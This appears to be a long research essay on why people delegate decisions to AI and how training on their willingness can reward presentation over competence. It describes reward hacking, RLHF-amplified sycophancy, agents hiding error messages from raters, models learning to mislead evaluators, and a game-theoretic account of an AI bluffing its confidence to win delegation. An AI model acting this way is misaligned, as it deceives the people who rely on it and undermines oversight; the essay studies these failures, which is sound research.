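In a further experiment with 450 people, half earned 20 cents for a right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports that the payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted most of it.

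The puzzles gave people little reason to withhold an answer, but outside the laboratory it is often sensible to admit that one doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could answer or decline to answer six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so its accuracy could not explain people's reliance on it.

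In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication that used recorded answers from the same model, the rates were 44% without the AI and 3% with it. The advice had this effect even when people didn't ask for it. When it appeared on the screen automatically, and no money was at stake, they declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without it.

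Across the experiments without money at stake, people with access to the AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for those without it. People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. One of the experiments also measured confidence, which, without stakes, averaged 76 out of 100 for people with the AI and 30 for those without it.

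In an experiment with 843 people, Marcoccia and colleagues paid half of them ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this at every question. Among people with the AI, those who were paid this way consulted it less often than those who weren't, and declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. They got 16% right, so they must have got about 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of six cents per question. People without the AI declined 41% and lost about half a cent per question. Marcoccia and colleagues see a parallel in work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people made fewer errors of commission if they had to answer for their accuracy.

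These figures come from questions chosen to make one model fail. GPT-5.5 and other recent models often answered most of them correctly, though all of those tested failed on the hardest. With an AI that is usually right, people would have good reason to answer more questions. But the rise in confidence is a problem for any measure of willingness, because if a fluent answer makes people feel they know something they don't, they will also misjudge how well the AI has helped them.

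AI advice can also correct people's mistakes. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 adults saw no AI advice, had to click for it, saw it by default, or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. In a scenario about choosing a meeting room, showing the advice by default significantly reduced sunk-cost bias, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. The team adds that an AI may supply a plausible but bad reason for an unsound choice.

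### Questions without a known answer

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people followed bad advice. For many decisions that people might want to delegate, nobody knows the right answer. One example is observational causal inference, which means working out what caused what from data that didn't come from an experiment. A streaming company may want to know whether a new feature keeps subscribers from leaving. If subscribers chose for themselves whether to use it, those who did may have been keener on the service from the start. Analysts have to decide which differences between the groups to adjust for, and competent analysts can choose differently and reach different conclusions.

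In 2026, Herdagdelen and colleagues, of the Anthropic Fellows programme, ran a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference. They randomly assigned which way an AI agent leaned, and the practitioners followed its lean 86% of the time.

The random assignment makes the result informative even though nobody knows the right conclusions. If an agent leans towards a conclusion because the data support it, an expert who follows the agent may be responding to the same data. A lean assigned at random contains no information about the truth, so any effect it has on the experts' conclusions is the agent's influence. Some of the 86% is coincidence, because an expert who had already made up her mind would still match a random lean some of the time. But the figure is still high, and these were practitioners working in their own field.

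Following the agent may not be foolish if the data support either conclusion about equally well, but it leaves the outcome to whoever or whatever determines which way the agent leans. If two teams analysed the same data with agents that lean in opposite directions, they could easily reach opposite conclusions and both be satisfied with their agent. Neither team would learn from a result that it had been wrong, whereas the people answering questions about films could tell when they lost a bonus. Both teams might then be more willing to delegate the next analysis.

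Developers of agents that infer cause and effect from observational data have to evaluate them without knowing the correct answers. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) presents one such agent, built on Netflix's existing tools for this analysis. The agent follows set templates, checks the study's design and tests how sensitive the conclusion is to the assumptions. People can inspect and reproduce each step, so they can judge whether the agent worked properly even if they can't verify its conclusion. But they have to do this checking themselves, and willingness to delegate would let them skip it.

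### Confidence and length

When people can't check an answer, they have to judge it largely by its presentation. Experimenters have measured how presentation affects self-reported trust in a system and adoption, but they have measured its effect on delegation much less often. A cue that affects one of the three may not affect the others.

The evidence is fairly consistent that stated confidence affects trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarizes a study of an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced both people's intention to trust the system and their agreement with its answers. Agreeing with an answer is close to adopting it. This effect is useful if the AI expresses uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated how accurate language models were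 when they read the models' usual explanations. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence in its answers, people's estimates improved.

The same research found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. It measured people's beliefs about accuracy, which are a form of trust. Longer explanations could help readers by giving them more to check, so a developer can't fix the problem just by making every answer short. But a reward based on people's trust would favour padding whenever padding is easier to produce than a better answer.

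### Warmth and personalization

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a friendly tone and a personal touch help an AI assistant win people over. They gave 407 people a scenario in which an invented city was deciding whether to build automatic flood barriers. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. Then they talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again.

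All the assistants used the same prewritten arguments. The warm version opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The personalized version mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew its analogies from them. One group's assistant had both features, and another's had neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive, as measured by the change in people's confidence in the experts. Warmth or personalization alone made the assistant less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and Yazan and colleagues detected no difference between groups in how many changed their decision. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but neither warmth nor personalization worked by raising trust.

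These cues changed people's attitudes but had no detectable effect on adoption, and the experiment didn't measure delegation. With about a hundred people in each group, it could have missed a small effect. Praise and emojis are also crude ways to show warmth, and a participant told "Let me explain it based on your background" may well feel she is being sold something. Training could find subtler methods. The experiment is also weaker evidence that people prefer an AI to experts than it may appear, because the assistant always had the last word and no group heard the same counterarguments from a person.

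Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more often, which makes it harder to predict behaviour from reported trust.

### Deliberately misleading explanations

Yazan and colleagues' arguments were opinions about an imaginary project, so there was no right answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations written to make a wrong answer convincing. They imagine an attacker who can change how an AI explains its answer but not the answer itself, for instance by tampering with the software that displays the explanation. More than 200 people saw correct answers with honest explanations and wrong answers with misleading ones. Fan and colleagues varied the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout.

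People reported almost as much trust in the wrong answers as in the right ones. The misleading explanations that worked best resembled an expert's writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and the kind of reasoning usual in the field. A style that didn't suit the subject sharply reduced trust. People were easier to mislead when tasks were harder. They were also easier to mislead on factual subjects such as medicine and business than on mathematics or law. Younger people, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were the most susceptible.

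The experiment measured trust, so we don't know how many people would have delegated a decision. The similar ratings for right and wrong answers may also partly reflect how hard the questions were. If people couldn't judge the answers, they might have trusted a wrong answer nearly as much as a right one even with a plain explanation. But the difficulty of the questions can't explain the differences between styles, which show that presentation mattered.

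Fan and colleagues also found that people's trust on each task depended mainly on the explanation given for that task, with little carry-over from earlier ones. Impressions did carry over between the grammar, travel and picture questions, but there people chose before they saw an answer and had only those impressions to go on. An explanation may outweigh earlier impressions once people have one to read. A pitch for delegation falls between the two cases, because the person has no answer to inspect but does have the AI's account of how well it will choose.

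### Agreement with the person's reasons and decisions

People may also favour an AI because they agree with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement about what to do from agreement about why. Suppose someone who cares most about family has to choose between a promotion and more time with her children. An adviser could recommend the family time because being present matters, or because turning down this job leaves her free for a bigger offer later. It could also recommend the promotion because the money would help the family.

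Park and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then set up three AI advisers for each person. One matched the person's values in both its decision and its reasons, one only in its decision, and one only in its reasons. Over eight everyday dilemmas, participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, about eight percentage points more than the adviser that agreed on everything and ten more than the one that agreed only on the decision. People looking for advice may find it more useful to hear a different conclusion from someone who cares about the same things.

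The pattern changed when participants considered giving the advisers new jobs, from further consultation to drafting messages for review and acting on the person's behalf. The adviser that agreed on everything gained about 13 points relative to the one that shared only the participants' reasons, although none of the three was consistently the favourite. Agreement therefore affected which adviser people said they would use, but its effect seems to have been different when they considered giving the adviser work. If this holds up, training on answers to "which of these would you ask?" would produce a different adviser from training on answers to "which of these would you hand this over to?", and the second would give more reward to an AI that reaches the conclusion the person already favours.

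The tasks were hypothetical, so nobody bore the consequences of the choice. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. That inference could be wrong, since someone who values family may still want the promotion.

### Assuming that the AI shares one's preferences

In Park and colleagues' study, people could read what each adviser thought, but someone about to delegate often has to guess. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had people make a series of economic choices, such as between a safe payment and a risky one, or between money now and more money later. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to the average choice of the language model GPT-4o.

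In every problem, participants' average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's actual choice. They also expected the AI to choose as they would themselves. Someone who dislikes risk, for example, would tend to expect an AI to invest her pension cautiously. People with more experience of AI predicted its choices no more accurately. Participants as a whole projected their own preferences onto other people to a similar extent, but predicted people's choices much more accurately.

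He and colleagues model how these mistakes could affect delegation. Suppose the woman can study her pension options herself, which takes time and effort equal to a loss of 9 and leads her to exactly the choice she wants. If she guesses, she loses 20. If she delegates, she loses the square of the gap between the AI's choice and the one she would have wanted, but she thinks the gap is half its real size. When the real gap is 8, she expects a gap of 4 and a loss of 16, so she studies the options herself and loses 9. When the real gap is 4, she expects a gap of 2 and a loss of 4, so she delegates and actually loses 16.

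A person who overestimates how closely AI choices match human ones can end up worse off with an AI that suits her better, because she is more likely to delegate to it by mistake. The AI may suit her better because a developer improved it, so improvements can harm people like her. It may also suit her better because her tastes are closer to the average, so people with unusual preferences may do better than people with ordinary ones.

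The experiment measured beliefs and did not let anyone delegate, so the excess delegation is a prediction of the model. GPT-4o is also an old system, and newer ones may choose more as people expect. He and colleagues think the tendency to project one's own preferences will last longer, because people with different preferences would still make different predictions about the same AI. An AI could correct the woman's mistake by describing how it would invest her money. In the example, this would make her less willing to delegate, so training for willingness would discourage the AI from telling her.

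### Reluctance to use a capable AI

People also ignore good advice. In earlier research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people who combined an adviser's estimate with their own usually moved only about a third of the way towards the adviser's, and would have been more accurate if they had given it more weight. The trivia teams passed up correct AI suggestions more often than they accepted wrong ones. A likely reason the film and puzzle experiments found so much deference is that people could see the AI's answer before settling on their own, whereas the trivia teams had to answer first.

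Some reluctance to delegate has nothing to do with accuracy. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people were most willing to automate tasks in communication and travel, and less willing in mental health, physical health and professional work. Since the survey assumed the AI was capable, at least part of the difference probably comes from what people wanted to keep for themselves. Those who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. Concern about privacy varied widely between areas of life, but it didn't predict people's answers once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

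Earlier research reviewed by Wheeler and colleagues found that people resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is particular about them. That fear is partly a judgement about competence, and may be sound. Another study in their review looked at 844 tasks in 104 occupations and found that for nearly half of them, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

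People are also more reluctant to delegate when the AI would have more control. In a study by Park and colleagues, participants could reject all three advisers on offer. They did so 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The advisers were equally capable in both roles, so a developer would be wrong to treat the lower willingness as a sign of lower competence.

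How this reluctance affects training depends on how the developer collects answers. Someone who doesn't want an AI to write the eulogy for her mother will probably dislike every pitch for the job. If she compares two pitches, her reluctance lowers both scores about equally and cancels out. She still has to pick one, and training reinforces whatever made that pitch less unwelcome. If the developer asks for a yes or no instead, the AI gets the least reward on the decisions people want to keep. A better eulogy may not change her mind, so the AI would get more reward by learning to talk her out of writing it herself.

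## How training widens the gap between seeming and being reliable

People's willingness to delegate to an AI system reflects how well it presents itself as well as how competent it is. A developer who only measured willingness could tolerate this, but training reinforces whatever raises the score, and presentation may be easier to improve than decisions. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

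### Picking the best of sixteen answers

Suppose an AI writes $n$ answers to the woman with the pension, each with a plan for choosing her fund, and the developer keeps the answer that makes her most willing to delegate. Her willingness after reading an answer is

$$w=q+s,$$

where $q$ is the competence of the plan and $s$ is the effect of its presentation. If $q$ and $s$ are jointly normal (both follow bell curves), the winning answer's $w$ is on average $i$ standard deviations above the mean. Here $i$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for $n=16$. An answer whose $w$ is one point higher has a $q$ that is on average $\mathrm{Cov}(q,w)/\mathrm{Var}(w)$ points higher. Multiplying the two gives the gain in competence:

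$$\Delta q = i\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,w)}{\mathrm{sd}(w)}.$$

The same formula with $s$ in place of $q$ gives the gain in presentation.

If $q$ and $s$ are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, then $\mathrm{Cov}(q,w)=1$ and $\mathrm{sd}(w)=\sqrt2$, so $q$ and $s$ each rise by $1.77/1.41=1.25$. The AI's plans get better, but the woman's willingness rises twice as much as their competence.

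An AI's answers may well differ more in wording than in substance. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for competence ($q$) and 2 for presentation ($s$), competence rises by only 0.21 and presentation by 3.43. The answers that she likes better are still more competent on average (the correlation is 0.24), but about 94% of the increase in her willingness comes from presentation.

Competence can also fall if it is negatively correlated with presentation. Caveats, for example, might make an answer more accurate but less reassuring. If the standard deviations stay at 0.5 and 2 and the correlation between $q$ and $s$ is −0.5, then $\mathrm{Cov}(q,w)=0.25-0.5=-0.25$, so competence falls by about 0.25 while willingness rises by 3.19. In general, selection lowers competence whenever the correlation is below $-\mathrm{sd}(q)/\mathrm{sd}(s)$, which is −0.25 here. A weaker negative correlation is therefore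 enough to lower competence when presentation varies more relative to competence.

### What the model leaves out

If competence and presentation are normally distributed, they change in a fixed proportion however many answers the developer chooses from, so a gain in competence never turns into a loss. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on how often extreme values occur. If the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is normally distributed, the correlation between the two shrinks towards zero only slowly as selection gets stricter, but if extreme discrepancies are more common, it can become negative, and stricter selection then does harm.

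Suppose $q$ and $s$ are independent again, each with a standard deviation of 1, but one answer in a thousand contains a pitch so persuasive that it beats any ordinary answer. A batch of 16 rarely includes such an answer, and choosing from it raises competence by 1.23 on average. A batch of 1,000 includes at least one about 63% of the time, and one of these answers then wins almost regardless of its competence. Choosing from 1,000 therefore raises competence by only about 0.97 on average, less than choosing from 16.

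*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated picking the highest-reward answer from up to 65,536 candidates. When the error in the reward followed a Lévy distribution, which produces enormous values quite often, the quality of the selected answers never rose significantly above zero. The paper also argues that the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original behavior, doesn't solve the problem when errors have such heavy tails. It is hard to say whether the errors that persuasive pitches cause in the reward are distributed like this.

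The model also omits noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings and found that identical content received ratings across the whole scale. Random noise slows selection, because some winners are merely lucky, but it doesn't favour presentation over competence. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would lower both gains in the equal case from 1.25 to 1.02.

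A more serious omission is that reinforcement learning changes which answers the AI gives, while selection can only choose among those it already gives. Reinforcement learning makes the winning kinds of answer more common and then repeats the process from there, so the AI can end up giving answers it would almost never have given at the start. The spreads and the correlation may change along the way.

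### When the reward model is the target

In RLHF, the developer maximizes a reward model's prediction of people's reactions, which adds another proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can fit people's comparisons of answers well and still be a poor target, because training can push the AI towards answers that have a high predicted reward but not a high real value.

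Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model as the standard of quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes their finding that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the trained model's score on the gold one.

In more recent experiments, quality levelled off and hardly fell. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models and measured quality with two stronger reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. In the selection model, the equivalent share is 50% when competence and presentation vary equally. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the KL penalty. Their measure of quality also relies on reward models,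 although independent AI judges agreed with it on about 85% of test comparisons.

The models learned different behaviours depending on the reward model's faults. Neither reward model checked facts. The one built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws or towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before this training. The one built on Llama gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Models trained on it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one, and left 67% or 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, depending on the model. The share of correct answers fell in every combination of model and reward model.

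Sycophancy, by contrast, did not grow, because answers that adopted a user's mistake earned about the same reward as answers that didn't. A fault that doesn't affect the reward persists through training, while one that raises the reward becomes more common.

### When training increases agreement

Whether training makes an AI more sycophantic depends on a covariance under the starting model, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). They consider requests in which the user has a false belief. Let $A=1$ if an answer agrees with the belief and $A=0$ if it doesn't. The ideal result of training, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, is to multiply the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The probability of agreement therefore changes by

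$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

where both terms refer to the starting model's answers. If the penalty is heavy enough that training changes little, this is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A,r)/\beta$. Agreement then becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, agreeing answers score 1, corrections score 0, and $\beta=1$. Training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by $e\approx2.72$, so the probability of agreement rises to

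$$\frac{0.3\times2.72}{0.3\times2.72+0.7}\approx54\%.$$

If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that rate to just under 3%. The reward's bias does much less damage when the model already assigns a high probability to the correct answer.

When optimization is stronger (a smaller $\beta$), average reward predicts less reliably which behavior training will increase, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives more weight to the highest scores. A few sycophantic answers with exceptionally high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections score better on average.

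The bias in the reward comes from the people who compare answers. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes their choices correctly, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correction are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the tenth answer's score must be very low for it to lose so often, and that pulls the average for agreement below the correction's score.

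To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On these questions, picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from a language model increased sycophancy as $n$ grew, while on the others it reduced sycophancy. Some of the difference in scores may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers.

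They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, because the people asking may believe the mistake in their question. If so, willingness to delegate is a particularly risky training signal, because the person deciding whether to delegate is usually the one who asked the question.

### A correction and its cost

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

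$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example above, $\lambda=1$, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and keeps agreement at 30%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training.

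The penalty lowers the quantity that training was meant to maximize. In the example, the reward minus the KL penalty stays at 0.30 with the correction instead of reaching 0.42. This is a real loss only to the extent that the agreeing answers deserved their higher reward. The practical problems are probably larger. The developer needs a detector that identifies answers endorsing a user's false belief, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. Calculating a separate penalty for each question would be impractical, so the researchers suggest a single penalty for all questions, which limits agreement only on average. The correction also leaves the original 30% in place.

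They have not trained a model with the correction. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty, but they used it in best-of-$n$ selection rather than in training.

To apply the same idea to delegation, a developer would need a detector for persuasion that the AI's competence doesn't justify. A fact-checker can catch an answer that wrongly agrees that muscle turns into fat, but nobody can yet check whether a pitch oversold a pension that will pay out in twenty-five years.

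Covariances predict some effects of real training runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, altered how much their reward models favoured features such as headings and lists. Before each run, they used the covariance between each feature and the change in reward to forecast how a small language model would respond. For the six altered reward models they analysed, the forecasts explained 82% of the response in formatting and length after 200 training steps.

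Their forecasts of quality didn't stay accurate as long. Over steps 20 to 30, they ranked the six reward models almost correctly by how much each widened the gap between reward and quality (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200 the ranking had reversed (−0.77). It did not reverse when the team switched to reward models trained on more data, so short trials aren't always misleading. But a developer who checked only the start of training could have chosen the wrong alteration.

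### When people see only part of the work

The raters in these models can read the whole answer, but someone who delegates may see only a log, a summary or an account balance. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a rater who sees part of what an AI did, guesses the rest, and prefers whatever seems best to her. Under these conditions, ordinary RLHF trains the AI to maximize how good its work looks to her.

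Lang and colleagues prove that when no policy both looks best to the human rater and is best, the best-looking policy must have at least one of two faults compared with the best one. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the rater overestimates the AI's work by more, and the work looks better as a result. The second is overjustification, in which the rater underestimates the work by less, but the work itself is worse.

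The proof rests on a simple identity. On average,

$$\text{apparent value}=\text{true value}+\text{overestimation}-\text{underestimation}.$$

If a policy looks better than the best one but is really worse, then overestimation must have gone up or underestimation must have gone down. More overestimation along with a better appearance is deceptive inflation. Less underestimation along with worse work is overjustification. (The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.)

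One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. Unless she is suspicious enough of the gap, the agent learns to hide its errors. Another example shows the effect of too much suspicion. A successful installation normally leaves no message, but if the rater tends to assume that silence means the agent skipped the step, the agent learns to print long logs that she would prefer not to see. An AI in charge of a pension could similarly leave charges out of its summaries, or avoid a good fund because the fund would be hard to explain.

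A developer who knew what raters believe about the things they can't see could allow for those beliefs in training. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, this method produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But the method can't recover information that the ratings don't contain. In the example with the hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed messages, so the developer can't learn from the ratings how much the rater would mind the suppression.

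The analysis also assumes that what people see depends only on what happened, so it leaves out agents that write their own progress reports.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether RLHF misleads real people, though the models they used are now old. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), they trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and a DeepSeek model to write programs. Evaluators then judged whether the outputs were correct, and earned more money when they judged correctly. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes per question, while ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes, during which they could run their own tests.

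For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
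|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly did. After training, the reading model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

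Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* traces much of this result to faults in the set-up. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs.

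Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with general preferences, using a newer Llama model and giving both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they removed the text that the original experiment had left out, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators. Their result undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF left accuracy flat, but it doesn't show whether people would have caught the remaining wrong answers.

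Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as realistic, since people often can't check long documents. That seems a weak defence of the experiment as a test of ordinary RLHF, where a developer would normally give the model the text it needs. But the faulty set-up does resemble delegating decisions that nobody can check. In terms of the selection model, cutting the stories left very little variation in competence for the reward to select, so nearly all the available gain was in presentation. A rater comparing two pitches for managing a pension is in much the same position as a reward model scoring answers without the story.

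A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that approval and misleading language rose together. RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On marketplace tasks, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). The increases were smaller on political questions, from about 4% for paltering to nearly 10% for weasel words. These figures don't show how many readers the model's responses would have misled.

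## Why an AI paid for delegation gains by overstating its confidence

When an AI asks a person whether to delegate a task to it, it can tell her how likely it is to succeed, but she usually can't check the estimate. If the engineer with a feature to build knew the AI's real estimate, she could compare it with her delegation threshold. But an AI rewarded whenever she delegates gains by giving a figure above that threshold, whatever its real estimate is.

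Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk carries less information the further the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's, until it carries none. The Confidence Game, the model that the engineer's threshold came from, applies this idea to AI.

### The Confidence Game

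Arghal and colleagues analyse a game with two rounds, each with a new task. The AI learns its true chance of success, which is high if the task is easy and low if it is hard, and reports either "high" or "low" to the engineer. She then delegates or does the work herself. The AI collects its fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails, and she sees how well it does only if she delegates.

The person delegating doesn't know whether the AI is honest or strategic. An honest AI always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever maximizes its total fees over the two rounds. AIs also differ in ability, meaning the share of tasks that are easy for them. After each round, she uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about the AI's honesty and ability.

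Suppose the AI succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, 60% of tasks are easy, and her threshold is 0.7. (To keep the example simple, all the AIs have the same ability.) If every AI were honest, she would delegate after each high report and do the hard tasks herself. Now suppose that half the AIs are honest and the strategic ones always report high. In 100 tasks, she gets a high report on all 60 easy ones and on 20 of the 40 hard ones. After a high report, the chance of success is

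$$\frac{60\times0.9+20\times0.2}{80}=72.5\%,$$

so she delegates. If only 30% of AIs are honest, she gets high reports on 28 hard tasks, the chance of success falls to about 68%, and she does everything herself. The dividing line is 40% honest. Below it, an honest AI with an easy task can't get the work either, because its report looks the same as a bluff.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose every AI reported the truth and the engineer knew it. She would then take a high report as proof that the task was easy. Easy tasks still go wrong one time in ten, so she would blame a failure on bad luck and think no worse of the AI's honesty or ability. A strategic AI with a hard task could therefore report high, collect the fee and keep its reputation when it failed.

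Once she expects some bluffing, a failure does count against the AI. If half the AIs are honest and the strategic ones always report high confidence, one failure after a high report lowers her belief that the AI is honest from 50% to about 14%, and she won't delegate in the second round. A success leaves her belief at 47%, so she will delegate again. Bluffing on a hard task wins the current fee but has an 80% chance of losing the next one, so it is worthwhile if the AI values the current fee more than 80% as much as the next.

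In equilibrium, a more patient AI bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. If it never bluffed, the engineer would attribute failures to bad luck, and bluffing would become profitable again. It therefore bluffs just often enough that one failure lowers the engineer's belief to the 40% threshold, where she is indifferent between delegating again and refusing. She delegates again after some failures and refuses after others, in the proportion that makes bluffing and honesty equally profitable.

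The more she trusts AIs, the more bluffing this allows. Working out the equilibrium for the example gives these rates for patient AIs, assuming that she is right about how many are honest:

| Honest AIs | Hard tasks on which a strategic AI bluffs | Hard tasks on which she gets a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 5% |
| 70% | 47% | 14% |
| 80% | 94% | 19% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

The person delegating gets four times as many bluffs when 80% of AIs are honest as when 50% are, even though far fewer AIs are strategic. When more AIs are honest, she has more reason to blame a failure on bad luck, so strategic AIs can bluff more often before a single failure is enough to lose her trust. Above about 81% honest, she keeps trusting an AI after a failure, so strategic AIs bluff on every hard task, however much they value the next fee. When they do hold back, making them more patient changes how often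 she forgives a failure but not how often they bluff.

People give a trusted adviser the benefit of the doubt, which makes overstating confidence safer for an AI with a good reputation. This holds even though people don't forgive failures at exactly the calculated rate.

### Hiding failures and avoiding tests

The engineer learns nothing about an AI's performance on a task she keeps, so an AI could also protect its reputation by talking her out of delegating. In the Confidence Game, this would mean reporting low on an easy task. Arghal and colleagues prove that this benefits the AI only if she treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest AIs report high on every easy task, so strategic AIs can reverse the meaning of the reports only if she believes that honest AIs are a minority. Even then, the strategic AIs also report high on some hard tasks.

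Human experts have a stronger motive to avoid tests of their ability if they earn nothing from the work itself. Fanny Camara and Nicolas Dupuis modelled an expert whose only reward is reputation. He leans towards advising against action because his audience then learns less about him, and a better initial reputation can make him less credible. An AI rewarded for each delegated task loses that reward when it declines one, which limits this behaviour. A developer who penalized failures without also rewarding delegation would remove that limit. Cursor's coding agent showed similar avoidance when it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

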